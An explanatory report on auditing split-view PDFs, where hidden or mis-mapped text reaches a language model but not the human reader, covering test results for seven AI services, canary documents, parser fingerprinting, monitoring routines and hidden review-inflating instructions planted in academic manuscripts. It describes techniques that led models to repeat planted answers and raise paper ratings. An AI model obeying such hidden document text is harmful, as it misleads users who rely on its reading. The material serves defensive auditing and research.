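Suppose a company wants to know whether a split-view invoice could mislead its accounts assistant. The auditor prepares a test file and a clean file that looks the same, then works through these steps.

1. Choose a question with two possible answers: a *visible answer* on the page and a different *planted answer* in the extracted text. The planted answer should be something the model would not produce by accident. If the page shows €4,800, then €8,400 is a poor choice, because a model could swap the digits without any help. In one of Liu and Ming's documents, the page shows the review code LARK-27 and the extracted text adds XQ9 to the end.
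2. Open the file in the PDF programs that the company uses and check that none of them displays the planted answer.
3. Ask an ordinary question that doesn't mention hidden text, because a real user wouldn't mention it either. Liu and Ming asked for a summary of two or three sentences for a daily news brief, or for a short answer copied from the document.
4. Ask the same question about the clean file, which has the same visible page but no extraction gap. If the planted answer still appears, something other than the gap produced it.
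5. Repeat both tests, with a new conversation each time so that one answer can't influence the next.
6. Record warnings, refusals and errors separately. Liu and Ming did not count a summary as a success for the attack if it only warned about hidden text.

A third file with the planted answer printed in plain view is also useful. If the model can't find the answer even there, the question is faulty, and a good result from the test file is uninformative.

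| Planted answer from the test file | From the clean file | From the file that shows it openly | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The extraction gap changed the answer |
| Yes | Sometimes | Yes | The planted answer is too easy to guess |
| No | No | Yes | The planted text did not reach the model, or the model disregarded it |
| No | No | No | The question can't reveal the gap |

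Auditors don't have to build the test files themselves, because Liu and Ming have released their documents and code.

### How many calls to make

Models can answer the same question differently each time, so one call proves little. If a gap changes the answer in a fraction *p* of calls, the chance that *n* calls all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Three calls have less than a 1% chance of missing a gap that changes the answer 80% of the time, but ten calls still have a 35% chance of missing one that changes it 10% of the time.

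Liu and Ming made ten calls for each combination of document, task and service. They give 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way of estimating a rate from a small sample, for eight and ten successes. The other two rows here use the same formula.

| Planted answers in ten calls | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–28% |
| 1 | 2–40% |
| 8 | 49–94% |
| 10 | 72–100% |

Ten calls are therefore enough to tell a gap that nearly always works from one that rarely does, but not to show that a service is safe. To rule out an error rate of one invoice in a hundred, an auditor would need about 300 calls without a failure.

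### What the seven services answered

Liu and Ming built a one-page document for each of the 25 gaps. They asked for a summary of 13 documents and asked a question with a short, exact answer about the other 12. They also asked a short question about 11 of the first 13, for a total of 36 pairs of document and task. One of the pages used for summaries reports that a library has reopened after repairs, but the extracted text has a different story in its place.

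They sent these to the vendors' own APIs with default settings, using models available in March 2026. To score a summary, they searched it for several words found only in the extracted text, then read every apparent success themselves. A short answer had to match the planted one exactly.

They also ran the clean version of every pair five times on each of the seven services, and none of these 1,260 runs produced a planted claim or answer. If the runs were independent, that would put the rate of accidental successes below about 0.24%. They weren't fully independent, because each file ran five times on each service, but the margin is large. The 2,520 calls with test files produced the planted content at least 1,296 times, compared with about six accidental successes expected at a rate of 0.24%.

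GPT-5.4 was exposed to the most gaps, 21 of the 25. Grok 4.2, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen-Long were exposed to 17 each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 15, GLM-5.1 to 14 and Gemini 3 to 12.

These totals count a service as exposed to a gap if the planted content appears in even one of ten calls, with either type of task. That makes sense for security, since one wrong payment may be enough to cause harm, but a service with a total of 21 could still answer correctly most of the time.

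Most of the exposed gaps worked nearly every time. With summaries, 69 of the 91 combinations of gap and service produced the planted claim at least once, and 65 of those did so in at least eight calls out of ten. With short questions, 100 of 161 combinations produced it at least once, and 96 of those did so in at least eight calls out of ten. The lenient rule therefore adds very little to the totals.

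The services were also exposed to different gaps. GPT-5.4 was exposed to all three gaps involving text declarations, all eleven involving invisible text, one of the three involving storage order and six of the eight involving incomplete fonts. Qwen-Long was exposed to all three storage-order gaps, which suggests that its extractor follows the order of the drawing instructions. GLM-5.1 was exposed to every kind of invisible text but to only one incomplete font.

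A test should include more than one kind of planted content. When Liu and Ming tested Kimi K2.6 with a whole hidden paragraph, Kimi's file service usually removed it. When they used the same mechanisms to add a few hidden characters to a visible code, most of the characters got through. Testing only hidden paragraphs would have made the filter look much better than it was.

Liu and Ming contradict themselves about Gemini's API. One passage reports no successful attack with incomplete fonts, but a later one lists that family among those affected. The disagreement is over at most one gap, because invisible text accounts for ten of Gemini's twelve exposed gaps, and text declarations, which the later passage also lists, must account for at least one more.

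### When the model has the page image too

Anthropic and OpenAI say in their documentation that they send the model page images along with the extracted text. If their software worked as documented during the tests, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had an image of the page when they gave the planted answers, so having both the image and the text was not enough to prevent those answers.

A model might reasonably rely on invisible text, since the image lacks the planted paragraph but doesn't contradict it. Text declarations are harder to explain this way, because the image shows one word and the extracted text gives another. GPT-5.4 was exposed to all three of those gaps. Perhaps it couldn't read the image well enough to detect the conflict, or it gave more weight to the text.

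The results don't show that page images are useless. Sonnet 4.6 was not exposed to ten of the gaps. In some of those cases, the model may have received the planted answer but used the image instead, and in others the planted text may never have reached it, but the final answer is the same either way.

An auditor can separate these explanations by extracting the text and rendering the page on their own computer, then asking the same question with the text alone, the image alone, and both. If the model gives the planted answer from the text alone but the visible answer from both, it is using the image to correct the text. This tests only the model's judgement, because it bypasses the vendor's PDF software.

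Google's manual leaves open whether Gemini 3 receives a PDF's embedded text at the default image setting. Liu and Ming used default settings, and for ten of the eleven invisible-text gaps, Gemini repeated text that the page did not show. Extracted text was therefore reaching the model, at least at the time of the tests.

### The same model on other routes

Liu and Ming repeated the tests on two cloud hosts and on the vendors' web chats. The table gives the number of gaps exposed on each route, out of 25.

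| Model | Vendor's API | Cloud host | Web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Azure) | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | Not tested | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | Not tested | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 (Qwen-Long) | Not tested | 13 (Qwen 3.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Bedrock) | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | Not tested | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | Not tested | 0 |

**Azure.** Four gaps no longer affected GPT-5.4: text off the page, text of almost no size, text of no height, and the two-column page. The first three are good evidence that different software processed the file. Once an extractor has decoded the text, tiny text and white text are both ordinary characters, so the model can't tell them apart. On Azure, the white text reached the answer but the tiny text did not, so some software must have removed the tiny text while it could still measure the type.

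The test can't identify that software. Microsoft may use another extractor, add a filter, or run a different version of OpenAI's code. The last is plausible because the same three kinds of invisible text stopped working on OpenAI's API with GPT-5.5, as the next section explains.

**Bedrock.** Sonnet 4.6 was exposed to 15 gaps through Amazon, the same number as through Anthropic's own API, but Liu and Ming do not name the Bedrock interface they used. As described earlier, Converse sends Claude only text unless the developer turns on citations. If they used Converse without citations, the equal totals would suggest that page images did little to protect the answers on Anthropic's API. If they used InvokeModel, Claude probably received images on both routes, so the equal totals would not show whether images help.

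Equal totals also don't guarantee the same 15 gaps. For this route, Liu and Ming report only that the total did not change. Someone choosing between Anthropic and Bedrock should compare the gaps one by one, since a company that processes invoices may care much more about altered digits than hidden paragraphs.

Sonnet 4.6 was exposed to four more gaps in web chat than through the API, and GPT-5.4 to two fewer. A company whose staff use the web chat therefore can't rely on tests of the API alone. The Qwen comparison is weaker because its two routes used different models.

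Liu and Ming ran the web tests by hand and don't give the number of attempts for each document. With fewer than ten attempts, the lenient rule would find fewer gaps. That could explain a small drop, such as GPT-5.4's, but not Sonnet's increase.

**Desktop applications.** Planted content reached the model's input for 16 gaps in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. These counts don't cover the model's answers, so a model running in either program might give fewer wrong answers than they suggest.

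### Gemini's web chat at 120 pages

Gemini's web chat had the best result of any route. None of the 25 gaps worked on one-page documents, although 12 had worked through the API. The simplest explanation is that the web chat gave the model only page images.

To find out whether this held for longer files, Liu and Ming added harmless pages in front of the page with the extraction gap.

| Pages in the document | Text declarations, out of 3 | Invisible text, out of 11 | Storage order, out of 3 | Incomplete fonts, out of 8 | Total, out of 25 |
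|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 21 |

The web chat apparently began to use extracted text once a document reached some length between 80 and 120 pages, and the user saw no sign of the change. Someone who had tested the service with a short invoice could later upload a 120-page contract and get an answer based on words that are not visible on the page.

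The table shows that the protection was gone by 120 pages, but the reason is less certain. Liu and Ming suggest cost, because rendering and processing images becomes more expensive with every page. That makes sense, but the trigger could also be file size or token count, which also grow with the page count.

An auditor can find the exact page count at which the change occurs by testing a 100-page file, then repeatedly testing the midpoint of whichever half contains the change. This would take about six steps. Repeating the search with nearly blank pages and then with dense ones would help show whether page count or token count triggers the change. If it always comes at the same page, the trigger is probably page count.

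Oddly, the web chat was also exposed to more gaps at 120 pages than Gemini's API was at one page. The two routes may use different extractors, or the API may also behave differently with long files. Liu and Ming did not test the API with 120 pages, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

### How far the results apply

Apart from Gemini's longer files, the tests used artificial one-page documents, and real contracts contain far more text. *IntraGuard* (2026), which proposes hidden text as a defence against reviewers who outsource their work to chatbots, argues that long academic manuscripts can dilute planted text during parsing and lead the model to give it less weight. If so, one-page tests would overstate the danger. But Gemini's web chat became more exposed as the document grew, so an auditor can't assume that longer documents are safer. Test files should be about as long as the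 documents the company really uses.

Vendors have also released newer models since then, including GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models, and no other research group seems to have published a retest of the 25 gaps on them. Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven vendors before submitting the paper, which gave the vendors a chance to fix some of the problems. The totals are best read as a record of these services in the first half of 2026, and a company should run its own test before relying on any of the services.

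The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the study for 2027. Acceptance is a good sign about the study's methods, but reviewers don't normally repeat the experiments. The released files make it fairly easy for someone else to repeat them.

### Hidden instructions in papers under review

Academic peer review provides evidence from real, full-length documents. Journals and conferences send manuscripts to reviewers as PDFs, and some reviewers give them to a chatbot, often against the rules. An author who expects this can hide an instruction in the paper. This is indirect prompt injection, which works only if the model receives the hidden text and follows it.

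In mid-2025, readers found instructions of this kind in several preprints on arXiv, a public server for research papers. Most of the attention went to white-text commands to give a positive review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) calls the practice an early warning for any system that uses AI to evaluate documents. It also cites a success rate of 98.6% for hidden instructions across different models, but in its own informal test, the instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments.

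In *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu, Salviati and colleagues tested whether the instructions planted in the preprints worked. They put five of them into two papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, and asked GPT-4o for reviews with four differently worded requests. The five instructions had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's ratings.

Instructions that Collu and colleagues wrote themselves raised GPT-4o's average rating of 26 rejected papers from 7.93 out of 10 to 9.79. On two papers, OpenAI o3's rating rose from 6.40 to 9.39, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose only from 7.23 to 8.19 with the more effective of two instructions. Much of the effect seemed to depend on formatting that imitated the boundary between the document and the user's request. When they removed this formatting from another instruction, its success rate fell from at least 90% of reviews to 5% or less.

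These tests also show why a clean file is essential. GPT-4o gave rejected papers nearly 8 out of 10 with no hidden instruction. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated* (2025) found a similar bias. Simple hidden instructions produced acceptance scores of up to 100%, but many models already favoured acceptance more than 95% of the time without them, so the instructions can have added at most five percentage points for those models.

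To learn why the instructions from the preprints had failed, Collu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the paper contained a hidden instruction. It said yes, so the text had apparently reached the model, but the model had not obeyed it. The same question is useful when a test file produces no planted answer, though the model may say yes only because the question is leading. Asking for a code that appears only in the hidden text would be safer, since the model can't guess it.

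The study also tested ChatPDF, a service that uses OpenAI's models with its own parser. Hidden text from two papers affected its automatic summaries in nearly every trial, with three uploads per file, so the different parser gave no protection here. The sample is small, and all the models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier.

Authors have continued to hide instructions in papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a biomechanics paper that its publisher retracted after a hidden instruction was discovered. It also reports that Nick Brown, who looks for problems in published research, found an instruction inside a figure in a separate preprint. The text was tiny and exactly the same colour as the graph, so a check for white text would have missed it. Brown found it by searching the PDF for the word "Ignore". Neither case shows that a reviewer gave the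 paper to a model or that the instruction affected a decision.

**Conference organisers now use the same technique against reviewers.** *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) put hidden instructions in every submitted PDF for any model reviewing the paper to include two particular phrases. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion.

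Each paper was in effect a canary document, and the phrases served as the planted answer. A review that contained both phrases showed that a model had read the hidden text. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, the instruction worked more than 80% of the time with most leading models. The organisers suggest that differences in how models read the PDF may explain some of the variation.

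The organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They found 795 reviews that broke this agreement, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 people. Of those people, 398 were reviewing in connection with a paper of their own, and the conference rejected the 497 papers linked to them. A person checked every flagged review, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden text. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review by someone under the ban at 0.0001.

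This is the strongest field evidence that hidden text in full-length papers reaches deployed models and changes what they write. But 795 is not an estimate of how many reviewers used a model, because the method was public for most of the review period and anyone who knew about it could remove the text or reword the review. The results also don't identify which services the reviewers used, so they can't be used to determine which route was safest.

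NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, did the same in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the telltale phrases NeurIPS used included "The claims of the paper". An honest reviewer could easily write that, so one such phrase is much weaker evidence than ICML's random pairs. The organisers declined to discuss their method in detail and may have used combinations less likely to occur by chance.

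In the NeurIPS case, honest authors also risked being blamed for the hidden text. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Word before he reviews them, and the conversion made some of the text visible. He thought the authors had planted it and rejected the paper, but withdrew the accusation when he found the same kind of text in another. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise individual papers, but Auer fears that others rejected papers without asking.

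## Identifying the hidden parser and noticing when it changes

Most vendors don't name the software that opens an uploaded PDF, but an auditor can learn a lot about it from its mistakes. Given the same awkward page, one parser returns the visible word, another scrambles the letters and a third returns nothing, and each usually gives the same result the next day. The outputs from a few canary documents therefore work as a *fingerprint* for the parser and as a baseline for detecting changes. If the same file later produces a different output, something in the pipeline has probably changed.

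### Four pages for 16 parsers

Liu and Ming put four of their 25 extraction gaps into a four-page PDF: a false ToUnicode table, a three-column page stored in the wrong order, and two composite fonts that each lack a different field. They ran the PDF through the 16 tools from their parser tests and cleaned up all the outputs the same way. Each tool produced a different set of four results.

Four pages are enough to tell the 16 tools apart because they test different parts of the parser. Two tools may handle columns the same way but a broken font differently. A broken font can produce correct text, unrelated Chinese characters or nothing at all, which increases the number of possible combinations of outputs. With only two possible outputs per page, there would be at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and each tool would need a different one.

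Liu and Ming looked for the smallest set of documents that would tell seven of LangChain's loaders apart, and settled on two. One is a page that shows the review code LARK-27, followed by the characters XQ9 in zero-height text, which a person can't see. The other is the page showing "ABC" from the earlier comparison of loaders.

| LangChain loader | Output for the page showing LARK-27 | Output for the page showing ABC |
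|---|---|---|
| PyPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | The glyphs' internal names |
| PyMuPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | CAB |
| PyPDFium2 | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| PDFMiner | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| Docling (text mode) | XQ9LARK-27 | The glyphs' internal names |
| Unstructured (fast mode) | LARK-27X | ABC |
| OpenDataLoader | LARK-27 | Nothing |

Suppose an application returns LARK-27XQ9 for the first page, which leaves four candidate parsers. If it returns CAB for the second page, only PyMuPDF fits. Glyph names would instead point to PyPDF. Docling also returns glyph names, but it puts the hidden characters before the code, so the first page would already have ruled it out.

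If the second page comes back as ABC, the loader could be either PyPDFium2 or PDFMiner. Liu and Ming write that their two documents separate all 21 pairs of loaders, but their table shows identical outputs for these two, so it separates only 20. Perhaps the full outputs differ in a detail the table omits. A third document should distinguish them, since PDFium was exposed to 22 gaps in the parser tests and PDFMiner to 17, which means at least five of the 25 canary documents affected PDFium but not PDFMiner.

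### Fingerprints in a live service

Fingerprinting is easiest when the service returns the extracted text, as Moonshot, Zhipu and OpenRouter's parsing engines do, because the auditor can compare it with the output of known parsers. Otherwise the only evidence is the model's answer, and the model may have tidied the text or read the page image instead. If the page shows "ABC", an answer of "ABC" could come from a good parser, from OCR or from the image. An answer of "CAB" is more informative, because nobody looking at the page would read it that way.

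Even a perfect match shows only how the service behaves. Liu and Ming warn that wrappers, updates, OCR fallbacks, clean-up and chunking can change a fingerprint or make two different parsers look alike. A vendor may also use a parser missing from the comparison, which could match one of the known tools by chance. An auditor should therefore record that a service "behaves like PyMuPDF on these two files", not that it uses PyMuPDF.

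The service's own account of its tools isn't conclusive either. Kimi's web chat once displayed a trace, an on-screen record of the tools used, that listed the Python library PyPDF2, but Liu and Ming found that the final answer was inconsistent with the trace. Other software may have supplied the text, or the model may have worked from something else, such as a page image.

An auditor often doesn't need the parser's name. A company processing invoices benefits more from knowing that the service returns zero-height text than from knowing which library returned it. The name helps when the auditor wants to run the same software locally on a suspicious file, and then a family of likely parsers is a reasonable place to start.

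### What a fixed model name leaves open

Developers often name a specific model in their requests to keep an application's behaviour stable. But five parts of the route from PDF to model can change, and naming the model reliably fixes at most one of them.

| What can change | Does a fixed model name prevent it? | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Usually, if the name refers to one version and not to "the latest" | Use the most specific name available |
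| The vendor's file service | No | Test it regularly |
| Default settings | Only partly, because the vendor can change the default for an existing model | Set every option explicitly |
| The parser library | No | Fix the version, if the developer runs the parser |
| The gateway's engine | No | Name the engine and store its output |

Some model names are aliases. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to a recent ChatGPT model, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records new snapshots on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. OpenAI recommends other models for production. "gpt-5.6" is also an alias and currently routes to GPT-5.6 Sol.

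Some of the software around a model can change while the model's specific name stays the same, as happened with two OpenAI repairs in 2026. On 13 March, OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 received images and told developers that "No action is required". On 25 September, it fixed another bug, which had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for some or all of the three days since their release. This time it advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

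OpenAI doesn't say whether either bug affected the page images it makes from PDFs. If the March bug did, it could have affected Liu and Ming's results, because they tested GPT-5.4 that month and some of their calls may have come before the fix and others after.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

Liu and Ming repeated their tests of model answers on other versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were each exposed to 21 gaps. GPT-5.5 was exposed to 18, as text off the page, text of almost no size and text of zero height no longer worked. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were all exposed to the same 15 gaps.

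The three Claude models differ considerably in ability. If the outcome depended mainly on a model's judgement, a stronger model should have avoided at least a few of the gaps that affected a weaker one. Liu and Ming conclude that a shared file service explains the result, which seems right.

The change in GPT-5.5 probably also happened in the file service. As on Azure, tiny text disappeared but white text did not, a distinction the model couldn't have made itself. OpenAI also changed the default image detail with GPT-5.5, according to its 24 April changelog. A sharper image might help a model detect a discrepancy, but it wouldn't explain why white text still got through.

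It is less clear whether the change came with the model or whether OpenAI updated the file service for every model between the tests. Liu and Ming tested GPT-5.4 in March, before GPT-5.5 was available, and they don't give dates for the added tests. If they tested GPT-5.3 alongside GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3's 21 gaps would count against an update to every model.

Anyone with API access can check this by resending the three affected canary documents to GPT-5.4. If the planted answers still appear, OpenAI processes PDFs differently for the two models. If they no longer appear, file handling has changed even for applications that used the model name GPT-5.4 throughout.

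### A gateway that swaps the engine

OpenRouter has retired its "pdf-text" PDF engine and now redirects requests for it to "cloudflare-ai". Old code keeps working, but different software now opens the files. A developer who had tested "pdf-text" would get no error to prompt a new test.

The parser can also change if a request doesn't name an engine. If a model gains native file handling, OpenRouter would presumably stop parsing the file itself and forward it to the provider. Native handling doesn't produce annotations, so an application could treat their disappearance as a warning.

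### Failures that developers noticed first

Individual developers have posted on OpenAI's developer forum about sudden changes in file handling. Nobody seems to have checked these reports independently, but they are useful examples of what a monitor should catch.

In *MAJOR BUG* (2025), a developer reported that scanned PDFs had stopped working through OpenAI's Responses API, although they had worked that morning. PDFs with ordinary text still worked. Others reported the same problem, and someone replied that the team was urgently looking into it.

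One developer in *MAJOR BUG* narrowed down the cause by sending a text PDF and a scanned PDF through both of OpenAI's APIs. Only the scan sent through the Responses API failed, apparently from about 24 June 2025. Since the other API could process the scan and the Responses API could process the text PDF, the fault was probably in how the Responses API handled page images. A monitor that used only PDFs with ordinary text would have missed it.

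Another fault was intermittent. A developer in *Files API issue when sending pdf files to extract out info* sent the same kind of PDF request 100 times and recorded the input tokens. The count was 1,874 in 49 calls and 62 in the other 51. Sixty-two tokens were enough for the question but not the document, so the model had apparently never received the file's contents in about half the calls. A model may still write something plausible without the file, but the token count makes the failure obvious.

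Announced improvements can also cause failures. On 24 February 2026, OpenAI expanded the range of file types its API accepts. In *Responses API now has expanded file input types*, a developer reported that every PDF their application sent by web address had failed with an "unsupported file" error since that day. Uploading the file first and sending its ID avoided the error. Because the failure was visible, a test run that morning would have caught it before customers did.

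### Changes in the manuals

Old copies of a manual can show that a limit or default has changed, but not exactly when, since a vendor may update the manual and the service at different times.

| Subject | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per request, Anthropic | 100, in the beta manual | 600 in May 2026, or 100 for models with a 200,000-token window |
| Tokens per page, Anthropic | 1,500–3,000, apparently for the whole page | 1,500–3,000 for the text, with image tokens extra |
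| Image detail for PDFs, OpenAI | No setting in May 2026 | Low, high or auto by October 2026 |
| Pages per request for Claude, AWS | 100, with no exception for models with larger windows | Not applicable |

Anthropic's *PDF support (beta)* was written when only two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted PDFs. It gives the same range of tokens per page as the May 2026 manual, but the range probably means something different. The beta manual gives it for the page as a whole, while the later manual gives it for the text and adds image tokens separately. A developer who still read the range the old way would leave the image tokens out of their estimate.

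The AWS limit may be left over from Anthropic's old one, or Bedrock may have a lower limit. An auditor can test this by sending Bedrock a simple 101-page PDF with a code on the last page and asking for the code. If the model returns the code, the limit is out of date for that route. An error would support the limit, and a normal answer without the code would suggest that some pages did not reach the model.

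Watching announcements isn't enough to catch every change. OpenAI had added a new setting for image detail to its manual by October, but the changelog has no entry for it. Someone who followed only the changelog would not have learned that newer models use high detail by default.

Comparing successive versions of the documentation itself would have revealed the change. OpenAI and OpenRouter both publish their documentation as plain Markdown files, so a small script can save the relevant pages each day and report any differences. Most will be trivial, such as a new model name in an example, so a person has to decide which ones require a test.

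### A monitoring routine

The company with the accounts assistant from the previous section could monitor its route as follows.

1. **Choose a small set of files.** Five canary documents would be a reasonable start: a false ToUnicode table, white text, text of almost no size, a two-column page and an incomplete composite font. Add a clean version of each, and one scanned page whose content appears nowhere in the file's text.
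2. **Freeze the files and requests.** Keep the same files, questions, endpoint and specific model name, and set options such as image detail explicitly. Run a second, smaller set with the default settings if the real application uses them.
3. **Send each file afresh.** An old file ID might still refer to text extracted months ago. On OpenRouter, leave out saved annotations, because it would reuse them and skip the parser under test.
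4. **Store the evidence.** Keep the full answer, any extracted text, the input token count, the model and provider named in the response, any error, and the time. Compare OpenRouter's parsed text itself and don't rely on the file's hash, which OpenRouter doesn't define clearly enough to show whether it changes with the parser.
5. **Run the set on a schedule.** Daily is practical for a small set. Run it again after any announced change to the model, the file service or the gateway, and before moving the application to a new model.
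6. **Repeat any surprising result.** If several more calls confirm it, save the new output as a separate baseline and rerun the full set of 25 gaps.

Testing each of these 11 files with three calls a day takes 33 calls. At 5,000 input tokens per call, a generous estimate for one page, that would be 165,000 tokens a day. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Sol, so the input would cost 33 cents a day, plus the cost of the answers. Longer files cost more but need testing less often. A monthly test of a 120-page file would be sensible, since Gemini's web chat behaved differently at that length.

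Token counts are more useful to track than cost. OpenAI charges less for input it has recently cached, and it cut GPT-5.6 Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, so the bill can fall while the model's input stays the same. Speed is also a poor signal, since OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026 without changing the model.

### How many calls to make

An auditor who sees no planted answers will want to know how high the true rate could still be. With a true rate of *p*, the chance that *n* calls all miss the gap is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as before. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

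*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Calls with no planted answers | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The bound for ten calls is slightly lower than the 28% given in the previous section because that figure came from a two-sided interval. Three calls in a day are very weak evidence of safety, but ten days of clean results give 30 calls and lower the bound to about 10%. Combining the days is valid only if the service stayed the same throughout.

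Fewer calls can reveal a change, because most of Liu and Ming's combinations of gap and service produced the planted answer either never or almost always. If a canary document has produced it in 80% of calls and nothing has changed, the chance of three calls in a row without it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Testing five such documents with three calls each a day would give about 15 false alarms a year, so the auditor should make another ten calls before concluding that the parser has changed. Documents that produce the answer nearly every time would give far fewer false alarms.

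Partial changes are harder to detect. For example, a canary document might produce the planted answer in eight of ten calls last month and four of ten this month. If the 12 planted answers were distributed at random among the 20 calls, a drop at least this large would happen about one time in twelve. Thirty calls each month would give a much clearer answer.

Detecting intermittent failures also takes repeated calls. With the fault in the forum post, where the file arrived in 49 of 100 calls, three calls would all succeed about 12% of the time, and ten would all succeed less than 0.1% of the time. Spreading the calls over the day is better, since a vendor may install an update on some of its servers before others.

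### Telling a parser change from a model change

When a result changes, the auditor can repeat the text-only and image-only tests from the previous section on saved copies of the extracted text (including the planted answer) and the page image, then compare the answers with those from the baseline period.

| Answers from the PDF | Answers from the saved text | Answers from the saved image | Likely explanation |
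|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Same | The file service, parser, gateway or a PDF setting changed |
| Changed | Same | Changed | The model or service now processes images differently |
| Changed | Changed | Same or changed | The model changed, though the parser may have changed too |
| Same, but with a different token count | Same | Same | File handling changed without affecting these answers |

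The auditor can learn more from the token count by comparing each canary document with its clean version. Their page images look the same and should use the same number of tokens, so most of the difference in the count comes from the planted text.

For example, suppose a page with a hidden paragraph uses 2,650 input tokens and the clean page uses 2,400. A month later, the model stops giving the planted answer and both files use 2,400. The service has almost certainly begun to remove the paragraph before the model sees it. If the counts had risen to 3,650 and 3,400, the extra 1,000 tokens would probably come from larger page images, and the hidden paragraph would still reach the model.

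Anthropic's token-counting service lets developers do this without asking the model for an answer. Anthropic calls the result an estimate, so the auditor should sometimes compare it with the count from a real request. The method can miss some changes. Swapping one digit for another may not change the count, and Google doesn't charge for a PDF's native text. Different models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so the comparison is most reliable when the model stays the same.

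Testing a second model from the same vendor can also help locate the cause of a change. If two Claude models stop returning the same three planted answers on the same day, the cause is probably a shared file service. If only one does, the auditor should first check that model and its default settings.

### Research on silent changes in model APIs

Researchers have developed several ways to detect a change in the model itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly request a single token of output and track the probabilities the API reports for it. Their test could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

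*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text samples from 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced text with a different statistical distribution from the original models. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in its March 2023 version to 51% in its June version.

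All three studies used text prompts rather than uploaded files, so their methods would miss a parser change if the model stayed the same. The methods are better suited to the saved-text control, where they could detect a model change more precisely than a few short answers can. The cheapest method needs log probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-6 Astra. Developers also can't change that model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, so an auditor has to compare repeated answers instead.

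## Checking a document before it reaches the model

Canary documents show how a service treats PDFs in general. To find out whether a particular invoice is safe to give to a model, an accounts department also has to check the file itself. *Invisible Ink* (Wermelinger, 2025), a talk for the PDF Association, compares four ways of doing this. Wermelinger is an engineer at Pdf Tools, which sells PDF software. He rated the methods by his own judgement and gave no timings.

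| Check | How it works | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Searches the file for known hiding techniques | Low | Fast |
| Position-based extraction | Puts the text in order by its place on the page | Medium | Fast |
| Render and compare | Draws the page and removes content that has no effect on the picture | High | Slow |
| Render and OCR | Draws the page and reads the text back from the picture | Very high | Very slow |

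Position-based extraction repairs text whose stored order differs from its order on the page. In Wermelinger's example, the page shows "raptor" but the file stores the same letters in the order "parrot". Position-based extraction doesn't help with a false ToUnicode table, because the extracted letters are wrong even though their positions are correct.

### Giving the model only the picture

If an application renders every page and gives the model only the images, text that leaves no mark on the page can't reach the model. The invoice's false total of €8,400 disappears too, because the renderer doesn't use the ToUnicode table. Liu and Ming consider this approach the strongest defence against split-view PDFs, if the service applies it consistently.

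The application usually has to render the pages as images itself, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can add the extracted text to the model's input if they receive the original file.

It also has to render every page, or it may lose its protection on long documents, as Gemini's web chat did. A converter that runs OCR only on pages without stored text has a similar weakness, because an attacker's page normally has stored text and so gets skipped. If a document is too long to render, it is safer to reject or split it than to fall back on extraction.

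**Time.** Liu and Ming converted academic papers to images with Poppler and read them with Tesseract, an open-source OCR program, which took over 20 seconds per paper on a fast desktop computer. They don't give the papers' average length, but the 100 scientific articles in Tremblay Taillon and Langlais's *eSciBench* average 19.5 pages. If Liu and Ming's papers were about as long, the process took roughly a second per page. An application that sends the images straight to a vision model can skip the OCR.

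By Anthropic's figures, a ten-page contract would take 15,000 to 30,000 tokens as text and up to 48,000 as images on Claude 4.7 and later. Those models use up to 4,760 tokens for an image of a US Letter page. At $2 per million tokens, the text would cost 3 to 6 cents and the images up to about 10 cents. An application that already sends whole PDFs to Anthropic pays for both text and images, so sending only images would probably lower its bill.

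The loss of accuracy is harder to state because the blurred small print and silent word changes described earlier vary with the model and the page.

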